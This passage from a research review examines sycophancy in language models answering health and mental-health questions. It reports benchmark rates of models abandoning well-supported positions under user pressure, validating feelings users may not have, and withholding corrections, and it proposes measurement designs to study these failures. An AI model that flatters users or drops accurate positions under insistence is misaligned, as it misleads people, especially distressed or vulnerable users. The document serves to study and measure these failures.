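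In the main FIGS experiment, eight current models answered simulated users in 500 scenarios. Under an ordinary prompt, the share of conversations that were sycophantic ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common failure was dropping a well-supported position because the user insisted. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a study of first replies alone would have missed nearly all of them.

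These rates don't estimate how often models give way in everyday use. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario. If a particular DeepSeek model failed only one, they kept that one. The simulated users were also meant to pressure the models. The judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. No clinicians took the test for comparison.

GPT-6 Astra gave way about as rarely as Grok (27.4%), but it failed to acknowledge users in only 0.9% of the scenarios designed to test this, compared with Grok's 26.4%. A model can therefore be warm and still correct users. The table shows how different instructions affected two of the models. Each cell gives the rate of sycophancy, followed by the rate of failures to acknowledge the user.

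| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt for accuracy and warmth | Prompt for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% / 5.5% | 24.9% / 0.9% | 7.4% / 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% / 0.9% | 8.2% / 0.9% or less | 3.1% / 15.5% |

The researchers wrote the prompt for accuracy and warmth to match their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, Gemini gave way much less often under this prompt without becoming colder. The models can therefore disagree warmly, as the clinical guidance describes, but under ordinary instructions they often don't keep doing so. This looks more like a habit that training has left in place than a norm the models have fully learned.

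### When validation misses

Clinicians reading models' replies complain less about the validation than about what follows it. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied ruptures, which are breakdowns in the working relationship between therapist and client. For example, a client might agree with everything the therapist suggests without meaning it, or complain that the sessions aren't helping. The researchers adapted 21 short conversations from a manual on ruptures and asked ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 to write the next reply. Twenty-two mental health experts, some of them trainees, said how they would respond and then rated the models' replies.

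The average rating was 2.99 out of 5. Nobody rated the experts' own answers, so we can't tell whether clinicians would have scored higher. The experts also evidently knew the replies came from models, since one called them "better than expected for AI".

Validation was among the most common responses from both experts and models. Experts began with it, then explored the problem, explained their reasoning and sometimes gently challenged the client. The models often responded mainly with validation or a change of task, and experts thought the models hurried on to solutions before the client could say more. The models' responses were narrower partly because the study required each model to choose one strategy from a list of ten, while experts could combine several.

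Some experts also thought the models were validating feelings the client might not have. One said the replies assumed the person was "in a lot of pain", and another said that validation based on such a guess "might be really off". The problem here is more that the models misunderstood the client than that they were too kind, and asking the client would often have prevented it.

The experts disagreed about how much a model should agree with a client. One said sycophancy helps because the situation needed validation. Another said it can hinder because it "doesn't challenge thinking", and a third said growth may require conflict and disagreement. Several thought the right amount depended on timing, with support first and challenge later. A panel of clinicians may therefore agree that a client needs correcting but disagree about whether to do it in the next message.

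Smaller models also have trouble judging when to validate a speaker. In *I Understand How You Feel*, Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 8B parts of emotional conversations in English and Japanese and asked whether the next reply should validate the speaker. About 36% of the next replies in the original conversations were validating. We calculate from the reported error rates that Llama recommended validation about 90% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano about 69%.

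The original replies are an imperfect standard, because validation might have been reasonable even where the original reply didn't offer it. When three native speakers judged a balanced sample of 200 turns, they recommended validation for about 67% of them, although the original replies had validated in only half. Llama recommended it for about 97% of the same turns, and GPT-4.1 nano for between about 45% with a simple prompt and 90% when told to reason step by step (all our calculations). Llama clearly recommended validation more often than the native speakers did, but whether GPT-4.1 nano did depends on the prompt. Both models are small, and neither was replying to anyone in this test.

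Misplaced positivity is a related failure in which a reply tries to cheer someone up instead of acknowledging what is wrong. *Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2026) distinguishes replies that dismiss a concern, play it down or offer unrealistic hope. For example, a reply might tell someone who has failed a test three times that believing in themselves will fix everything. An emotion classifier could label such a reply as caring or approving, even though the reply does little for the person.

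Their comparison of Reddit users with Llama 3.2 1B found dismissive positivity in 15.4% of the model's replies about grief and stress, compared with 7.0% of people's. In replies about milder problems (relationships and general advice), people played the problem down more often than the model did (56.8% against 19.4%). These figures deserve little weight because the model is tiny, annotators agreed poorly on the grief and stress cases, and the percentages are inconsistent. For example, the paper reports no misplaced positivity in 64.2% of people's replies to the milder problems, so at most 35.8% could have played the problem down, not 56.8%.

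### What withheld correction does to people

Most of the studies above measure what models write, not how it affects readers. The main exception is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), an experiment by some of the researchers behind ELEPHANT. Cheng and colleagues reported that people became less likely to take responsibility for their actions and apologise after a model validated what they had done. Users also often preferred the sycophantic models, so user satisfaction is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

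The experiment measured a limited kind of harm. It measured intentions, and someone who says they won't apologise today may do so next week. The conflicts were also personal. The experiment doesn't show that a flattering model makes patients stop their medicines, delay treatment or drink more.

Other harms are inferences from these results. Cheng and colleagues expect that repeated validation could entrench unfounded beliefs, because a model lacks the social ties that lead a friend to consider everyone involved in a quarrel. Li and colleagues suggest that the effects may be worse for people who are already lonely or distressed, since models withhold more criticism from them. Both arguments are plausible, but neither study followed users to test them. The evidence that models are less candid with vulnerable people is much stronger than the evidence about how this affects them.

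Reassurance can do harm even when it is accurate. People with health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness, may ask whether a symptom is dangerous, feel relieved by a kind and accurate answer, and then ask again when the doubt returns. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, asking for reassurance can become a compulsion, an act that briefly lowers anxiety and so strengthens the urge to repeat it. Therapists who use exposure and response prevention, a standard psychological treatment for the disorder, help clients face the feared thought without performing the compulsion. They often also coach relatives to stop giving reassurance.

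The right correction for such a person may be to stop answering the question. A model could answer the tenth question about the same headache as warmly and accurately as the first and still pass both ELEPHANT and FIGS, because neither measures repeated reassurance. Counting reassuring remarks in scripted conversations, as in the comparison of chatbots with therapists, would also miss the pattern unless the script included the repetition.

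A chatbot is available at any hour and doesn't tire of the question as a relative might, so it could keep the cycle going for longer. This is an inference from how therapists understand these conditions, since none of the studies described here followed anxious users through repeated requests. Refusing to answer is also risky, because a later message may mention a new symptom that needs a doctor, and a model that had learned only to withhold reassurance could miss it.

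## Tests that separate a habit of tone from a copied norm

A habit of tone and a copied norm can produce the same gap between models' and clinicians' replies in a single setting. To tell them apart, researchers need to change something, such as the setting, the facts of the case, the person asking or the model's training, and see whether the models' replies change with it.

### Does the models' tone follow the experts'?

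Suppose researchers find the share of caring replies from experts and from a model in each of several settings. They can then fit this line:

logit(model share) = a + b × logit(expert share)

The logit of a share p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds work better than percentages here because if 90% of a model's replies are already caring, that share can rise by only ten percentage points, however strongly the model responds to the setting.

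A model that copied the experts exactly would have a = 0 and b = 1. A model with a fixed tone would have b = 0, because its caring share would stay the same whatever the experts did. The constant a is the logit of the model's caring share in a setting where half of the experts' replies are caring, so a positive a means the model is warmer than the experts there.

The caring figures that Barone and colleagues report for physicians and for Mixtral's rewrites can illustrate the calculation, which is our own.

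| | MedQuAD | iCliniq | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' caring share | 7.8% | 33.3% | |
| Physicians' logit | −2.47 | −0.69 | 1.78 |
| Mixtral's caring share | 76.5% | 92.0% | |
| Mixtral's logit | 1.18 | 2.44 | 1.26 |

Dividing 1.26 by 1.78 gives a slope b of about 0.7, which makes the constant a about 2.9. On this reading, Mixtral's tone partly followed the setting, but it was also shifted towards caring by a large constant amount. Where half of the physicians' answers were caring, the line predicts that about 95% of Mixtral's would be.

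This is only an illustration, because a line can be drawn through any two points. With about 50 answers per group, b could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 2.5 through chance alone (our calculation, treating the groups as independent). The prompt also asked for a supportive tone, which would raise a. Mixtral was also rewriting the physicians' words, so its tone could have followed theirs even if it had learned nothing about the two settings.

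GPT-5's base answers give a very different slope. On MedQuAD, approval was dominant in 92.23% of answers, so caring was dominant in at most 7.8%, compared with 92% on iCliniq. That makes b at least 2.8, and the same calculation for Claude gives at least 1.9. Neither a fixed tone nor an exact copy would produce a slope well above 1.

Part of that steepness may come from counting only each answer's dominant emotion, since a slight change in wording can switch it from approval to caring. Averaging the scores for each label would avoid this.

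The slope b is more useful than the constant a for telling a habit from a norm. If a classifier inflates the odds of a caring label by the same factor for all of a model's text, it raises a but doesn't change b. A large a could therefore come from a habit or from the classifier's bias.

Random error in the experts' shares pulls the slope toward zero, so too few expert replies can make a copied norm look partly like a habit. For example, if the experts' true logits had a standard deviation of 1 across settings, and researchers estimated each from 50 replies with a true share near 10%, a perfect copy would show a slope of about 0.8 instead of 1 (our calculation).

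Researchers should also fit the line twice, once against what clinicians write and once against replies that a panel considers good practice. If models have copied a norm, they should follow the replies the panel approved more closely. The test needs settings in which clinicians' usual replies differ from good practice, such as rushed portal messages about bad news.

### Do models correct the right people?

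Signal detection theory separates two reasons a model might fail to correct someone. The model may not distinguish cases that need correction from cases that don't, or it may distinguish them but require very strong evidence before it objects. In the theory, each case provides some amount of evidence that a correction is needed, and the person or model answering makes the correction when that evidence passes a threshold.

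The hit rate H is the share of cases needing correction in which the reply corrects. The false-alarm rate F is the share of the other cases in which it corrects anyway. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into its position on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discernment, and a higher c means a higher threshold for speaking. This c is unrelated to the clinicians' average score, which was also called c earlier. The rates in the table are invented.

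| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Reticent model | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Undiscerning model | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

The reticent model distinguishes the cases almost as well as the clinicians do, but it has a higher threshold for correcting people. If that threshold fell to the clinicians' level, the model would correct 79% of the people who needed it and 11% of those who didn't. The undiscerning model has the same hit rate as the reticent one, but lowering its threshold would produce many more needless corrections.

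A high threshold can be appropriate. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of visual attention, explains that observers can adjust their threshold to the payoffs. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the reticent model's threshold is best only if a needless correction is about eight times as bad as a missed one. For the clinicians' threshold, the ratio is 1.6 (our calculations). A ratio of eight might be reasonable for a widow who has slightly misremembered what the doctor told her, but it is hard to defend for a patient about to stop an antidepressant suddenly.

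A single accuracy figure doesn't show which way a model tends to err. Dong and colleagues studied when models decide to use a tool, such as a search function. On one test, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely used the tool and Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

A low false-alarm rate is just as hard to interpret without the hit rate. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested models that check solutions for errors. When three of the models were shown an earlier round of checking and repair, their rate of wrongly flagging sound solutions fell by 2.8 to 6.5 percentage points, and their rate of catching faulty ones fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The models had mainly become more lenient, although in this case the change helped overall.

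The cases that don't need correction have to look as if they might. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, the models wrongly corrected only about 1% of accurate statements. When false alarms are that rare, small errors in counting them cause large changes in d′ and c. A patient who plans to stop sertraline this weekend is better compared with one who is tapering it with a doctor's agreement than with someone asking about clinic opening hours.

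Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correction. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated false statements after reading a model's response to them. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time when the response pushed back only indirectly, compared with 46.7% after an explicit refutation. German speakers' results were similar, but among Chinese speakers only a response that combined affirmation with indirect pushback changed beliefs significantly. A study should therefore report two hit rates, one for corrections that experts find in the reply and one for those that ordinary readers notice.

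The clinicians' threshold must come from real practice. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) had 45 emergency physicians decide which simulated patients to transfer to a trauma centre, and compared the decisions with existing guidelines. In the simulation, the physicians transferred 84% of severely injured patients and 37% of those with minor injuries. At their own hospitals, they saw a median of nine severely injured patients a year and transferred a median of two. For minor injuries, the medians were 579 seen and 15 transferred.

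Using the formulas above, we calculate a threshold of about −0.3 in the simulation and 1.4 in practice, with similar d′ values of 1.3 and 1.2. The figures for practice are rough because they come from medians. Among the 38 physicians with records, Mohan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the thresholds in the two settings. If clinicians' decisions to correct people differ as much between experiments and practice as their decisions to transfer patients do, their answers to invented messages would be a poor baseline for a model.

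### Changing one thing at a time

A direct way to separate tone from content is to rewrite replies so that only the tone changes. Researchers could remove the warmth from a model's replies, add it to clinicians' replies, and have people and classifiers score both the originals and the rewrites. If a classifier gives the warm version of a reply a lower disapproval score even though the warning is intact, the measurement is at fault.

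Keeping the content fixed is difficult. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reprints the prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues used to make replies warmer. The prompt instructs the model to preserve all factual details, add little length, and provide "sincere reassurance and encouragement". Reassurance about a symptom is a claim about the symptom, so a model may be unable to both provide it and preserve the facts.

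Automatic checks can miss such changes. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that rewrites emotional text more neutrally. The system measures how similar the two texts are in meaning, then uses a second program to check whether the rewrite contradicts the original. A rewrite that drops a warning would pass the second check because it doesn't contradict the original. Researchers should also check whether every claim in the original follows from the rewrite.

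A model may drop material when it rewrites a reply. Huber and Niklaus found that when Llama 3.1 rewrote people's arguments to improve them, the number of premises fell sharply, partly because the model merged sentences. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models greatly changed the meaning of essays even when told to make minimal edits, and that different models shifted the essays in the same direction. A person should check every rewrite used in a test.

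Changing who asks can show whether a model adapts to its reader. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, wrote 19 mental health cases in three versions, as if from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient, and sent them to 41 models. The models recommended consulting a professional in 66% of replies to clinicians and 95% of replies to caregivers and patients, and all 41 recommended it less often to clinicians.

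The advice also differed by who was asking. When asked what to recommend for binge-eating disorder, the models suggested lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for it in the United States, in 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% of replies to caregivers and 18% of replies to patients. However, Flathers and colleagues measured advice rather than warmth. The clinicians' versions of the question also used medical shorthand and named the diagnosis, so the person's role was not the only thing that changed.

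*ROUNDS* (2026) isolates the effect of the speaker's role more cleanly by giving models identically worded misleading advice about a diagnosis, attributed to either a clinician or a lay person. On one set of medical exam questions, the three general-purpose models were 4.5 to 14.5 percentage points less accurate when the advice was attributed to a clinician rather than a lay person, and the four medical models were 20.2 to 37.7 points less accurate. A general habit of agreeing would not predict this difference. Models may have learned that clinicians are usually right, which is sensible but makes them less accurate when a clinician is wrong.

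Researchers can also change the role the model plays. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models scored the replies for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing the user's interpretation.

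The friend and therapist roles both made the replies more soothing than the default. The friend role also increased endorsement and reduced reframing, while the therapist role did the opposite. Across all the replies, soothing and endorsement were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.04), which is strong evidence that warm wording need not come with agreement.

The replies the model wrote as a therapist are harder to interpret. They suggest that the model has learned something about how therapists respond but doesn't fully apply it when nobody asks for a therapist. A habit of tone could be overriding the norm it has learned, but the replies also fit a reasonable judgment that an ordinary chatbot shouldn't act as a therapist. No therapist answered the same posts, so the study can't show how close the model's replies came to a real therapist's.

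Settings whose norms favour bluntness are especially informative, because a model with a habit of sounding approving would still do so there, while a model copying the norm would be blunt. Peer review is one such setting. Reviews classified as model-written give higher scores, but Abdulhai and colleagues found that they also put less weight on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility. The higher scores could therefore reflect different criteria rather than softer judgment, so a test should give every reviewer the same criteria. Within health care, researchers could test replies that give emergency instructions, or replies to someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who repeatedly asks for reassurance.

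The most direct way to test where a habit comes from is to ask a model the same questions immediately before and after preference training and compare its replies. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how to make such a comparison trustworthy. Kaplan first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then trains copies of a model on known proportions of harmful advice to see how small a change the test can detect.

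Researchers could train models on data with different known proportions of examples in which the warmer reply wins. They could also reward warmth only in medical conversations, then test the model on questions about tax forms and broken code. If the model became warmer there too, a general habit of warmth could have begun as a clinical norm. Otherwise, the general habit would need another source.

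Kaplan also found that a model's reasoning can hide the effects of training. One model's answers looked unchanged until 90% of its training examples were harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model's answers changed steadily as the proportion of harmful examples rose. Tests of tone should therefore be run with reasoning both on and off.

Steering a model with persona vectors, as Zeng and colleagues did, can test whether warmth makes it correct less often. A highly empathetic model has little room to become more so, so steering it away from caring would be more informative. If hits and false alarms both rose while d′ stayed the same, warmth had been raising the model's threshold for correcting. If neither rate changed, tone and correction would be largely independent.

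Steering could also be a remedy. Dong and colleagues found that it moved models' thresholds for acting. Training a model to imitate its own steered copy made the change permanent in four models, without a significant change in discernment. But when steering raised one Mistral model's use of tools from 37% to 55% of cases, its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. A model steered to correct people more often could likewise start correcting people who were right.

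### What neutral prompts did to diagnoses

A model may sound unlike a clinician partly because of how patients write. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,697 patients' requests for a diagnosis, taken from an online consultation site that also supplied the physicians' replies. They had a model rewrite each message as a short clinical case in the third person, keeping the medical facts and removing emotion and irrelevant details. Five models answered both versions.

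| Measure | Models, original message | Models, neutral message | Physicians, original message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses per reply | 4.5–7.5 | 3.4–3.8 | 2.2 |
| Share of the most likely diagnoses included | 64–74% | 47–55% | 41% |
| Share of dangerous diagnoses included | 27–44% | 25–29% | 17% |
| Replies stating that the diagnosis is uncertain | 59–95% | 14–23% | 45% |

The neutral messages moved the models toward the physicians' style on the first three measures. The models gave shorter lists, though they also left out more of the likely and dangerous diagnoses. They had stated more uncertainty than the physicians, but with the neutral messages they stated much less than the physicians did.

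These measures cover lists of diagnoses and statements of uncertainty, not caring, approval or disapproval, so the study can't show that a neutral message makes a model less warm. The lists of likely and dangerous diagnoses also came from three other models, which favours replies that resemble a model's.

The rewriting changed the question as well as the tone. Every neutral message ended by asking for the single most likely diagnosis, which would shorten the list of diagnoses whatever the tone. Li, Sanchez and colleagues also removed only the emotional tone and first-person wording, or only the untidy format. Both moved the replies in broadly the same direction as the full rewrite, so the new question is unlikely to explain the whole change.

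The physicians gave their short lists in reply to the original messages, which included the patients' worry and detail. The models' replies came closer to the physicians' only after someone else had removed that material. The result therefore shows that models' style depends on how patients write, but not that models handle an anxious message as a physician would.

### Why a default can be a habit even if a prompt removes it

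A tone that a model drops on request can still be a habit, because it may be the model's default. The default is what matters to most patients, because it is the tone they get when they give no instructions about style.

*SyPS* (2026) measures these two properties separately. A model's baseline is the share of its replies that are sycophantic under neutral prompts. Its sensitivity is how often the sycophancy label changes when prompts describe the same situation in different words. A model can score high on both, and low sensitivity doesn't make up for a high baseline.

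When a prompt gets better replies than the default, as the prompt for accuracy and warmth did with Gemini 3.8 Flash, lack of skill is a less likely explanation for most of the failures. But the improvement doesn't show whether the default behavior came from raters' preferences, imitated text or a company's hidden instructions.

Prompts are more useful for exposing measurement problems. If researchers tell a model to write coldly, people agree that the replies are cold, and a classifier still labels them as caring, the classifier is responding to something other than caring. Prompts can also be an easy fix, but someone has to check the false alarms, because an instruction to challenge users could improve the hit rate by making the model challenge everyone.

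### A study that combines the tests

We propose a design with 20 settings, including bad news, drug information, bereavement, motivational interviewing and health anxiety. At least five would be outside health care, and several, such as code review, would have norms that favour bluntness.

Each setting would have 16 groups of four matched cases. Within each group, the cases would vary in whether the person sounds calm or distressed and in a fact that decides whether correction is warranted, such as stopping sertraline after six weeks or tapering it with a doctor's agreement. Dong and colleagues use a similar structure, in which a humidifier and a dehumidifier each appear with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one. Comparing the four replies would show whether distress changes the model's threshold for correcting the person when the medical facts stay the same.

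One case in each group should be a real message that a clinician has already answered, used with consent. Researchers would edit it to create the other three, and clinicians would answer those as part of the study. Clinicians should also write new answers to some of the real messages, so that researchers can check whether they correct people differently when they know they are in a study. Therapists who typed answers to scripted cases took under two minutes per message. At that speed, one reply to each of the 1,280 cases would take about 40 hours.

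A panel of experts in each setting would state the norm before seeing any replies. For each case, the experts would decide separately whether correction is warranted, how firm it should be, and whether it belongs in the next message or can wait. They would also write a few replies of their own, and scoring these like the others would show how much caring and disapproval the norm contains.

The tests should report disagreement among experts. When two clinicians reviewed the lists of dangerous diagnoses in the Green Shielding study, both thought something was missing in 20% of 50 questions, but at least one thought so in 56%. The main analysis could use cases on which nearly all the panel agrees and report disputed cases separately, because a model should not be marked wrong for taking one side of a question that divides its judges.

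Each model would answer several times under its default settings, through both the public app and the API. It would also answer under a word limit based on the length of the clinicians' replies. Because a limit may make a model sound curt, researchers should also report the unrestricted replies and count caring statements both per reply and per word.

Coders who don't know who wrote each reply would judge tone, stance and content separately. Clinically trained coders should judge the stance, because Chi and colleagues found that lay raters noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two trained raters agreed on. If researchers also used a classifier, they would need hand-labelled replies from both clinicians and models to correct its errors.

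The number of cases depends on how precisely the study has to measure discernment. With the invented rates for clinicians and the reticent model, 100 cases that need correction and 100 that don't would easily be enough to detect the difference in thresholds. But the margin of error on the difference in d′ would be about ±0.76, far too wide to conclude that the two are equally discerning. Reducing it to ±0.3 takes about 640 cases of each kind, which 20 settings of 64 cases would provide.

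Twenty settings would also give the slope b a margin of error of about 0.24, if the experts' logits had a standard deviation of 1 and the models' logits scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5. That margin is small enough to distinguish a fixed tone from an exact copy. We calculated these figures by treating the cases as independent. Matched cases are not independent, so the analysis should treat each group of four as one unit, as Kaplan does with paraphrases of the same question. A pilot study could show how much that changes the figures. Thirty-two cases of each kind are too few to estimate a threshold within one setting, so researchers would have to combine settings with similar norms.

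The table shows which results would favour each explanation.

| Test | Measurement | General habit | Copied norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone across settings | The gap nearly disappears when people score replies of equal length | b is near 0, and the model is also too warm about tax forms and code | a is near 0 and b near 1 when the comparison is with the panel's replies |
| Settings that call for bluntness | People find the bluntness that the classifier missed | The model stays warm and its corrections are weak or missing | The model becomes as blunt as the panel recommends |
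| Warranted correction | Coders find similar hit and false-alarm rates for models and clinicians | d′ is similar, but the model's threshold is higher in every group of settings | The model's threshold is close to the panel's and moves with the norm |
| Same content, different tone | Scores for disapproval change although the warning does not | Classifiers and people agree on the change in tone | Classifiers and people agree on the change in tone |
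| Before and after preference training | The change appears with one classifier but not with another or with human coders | Warmth rises in every subject | Warmth rises only where the norm calls for it |

A mixed result is likely. For example, a slope of 0.7 with a positive constant, confirmed by human coders, would mean that models adapt to the setting but start too warm. A threshold that matched the panel's for calm people but rose for distressed people would point to a narrower problem, which developers could address without making every reply colder.

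A model with low discernment (a d′ well below the clinicians') often fails to distinguish people who need correcting from those who don't, so politeness or good technique doesn't explain its missing corrections. Prompting it to correct people more often would produce more needless corrections along with the useful ones. Its medical judgment would have to improve before a change of tone could help.
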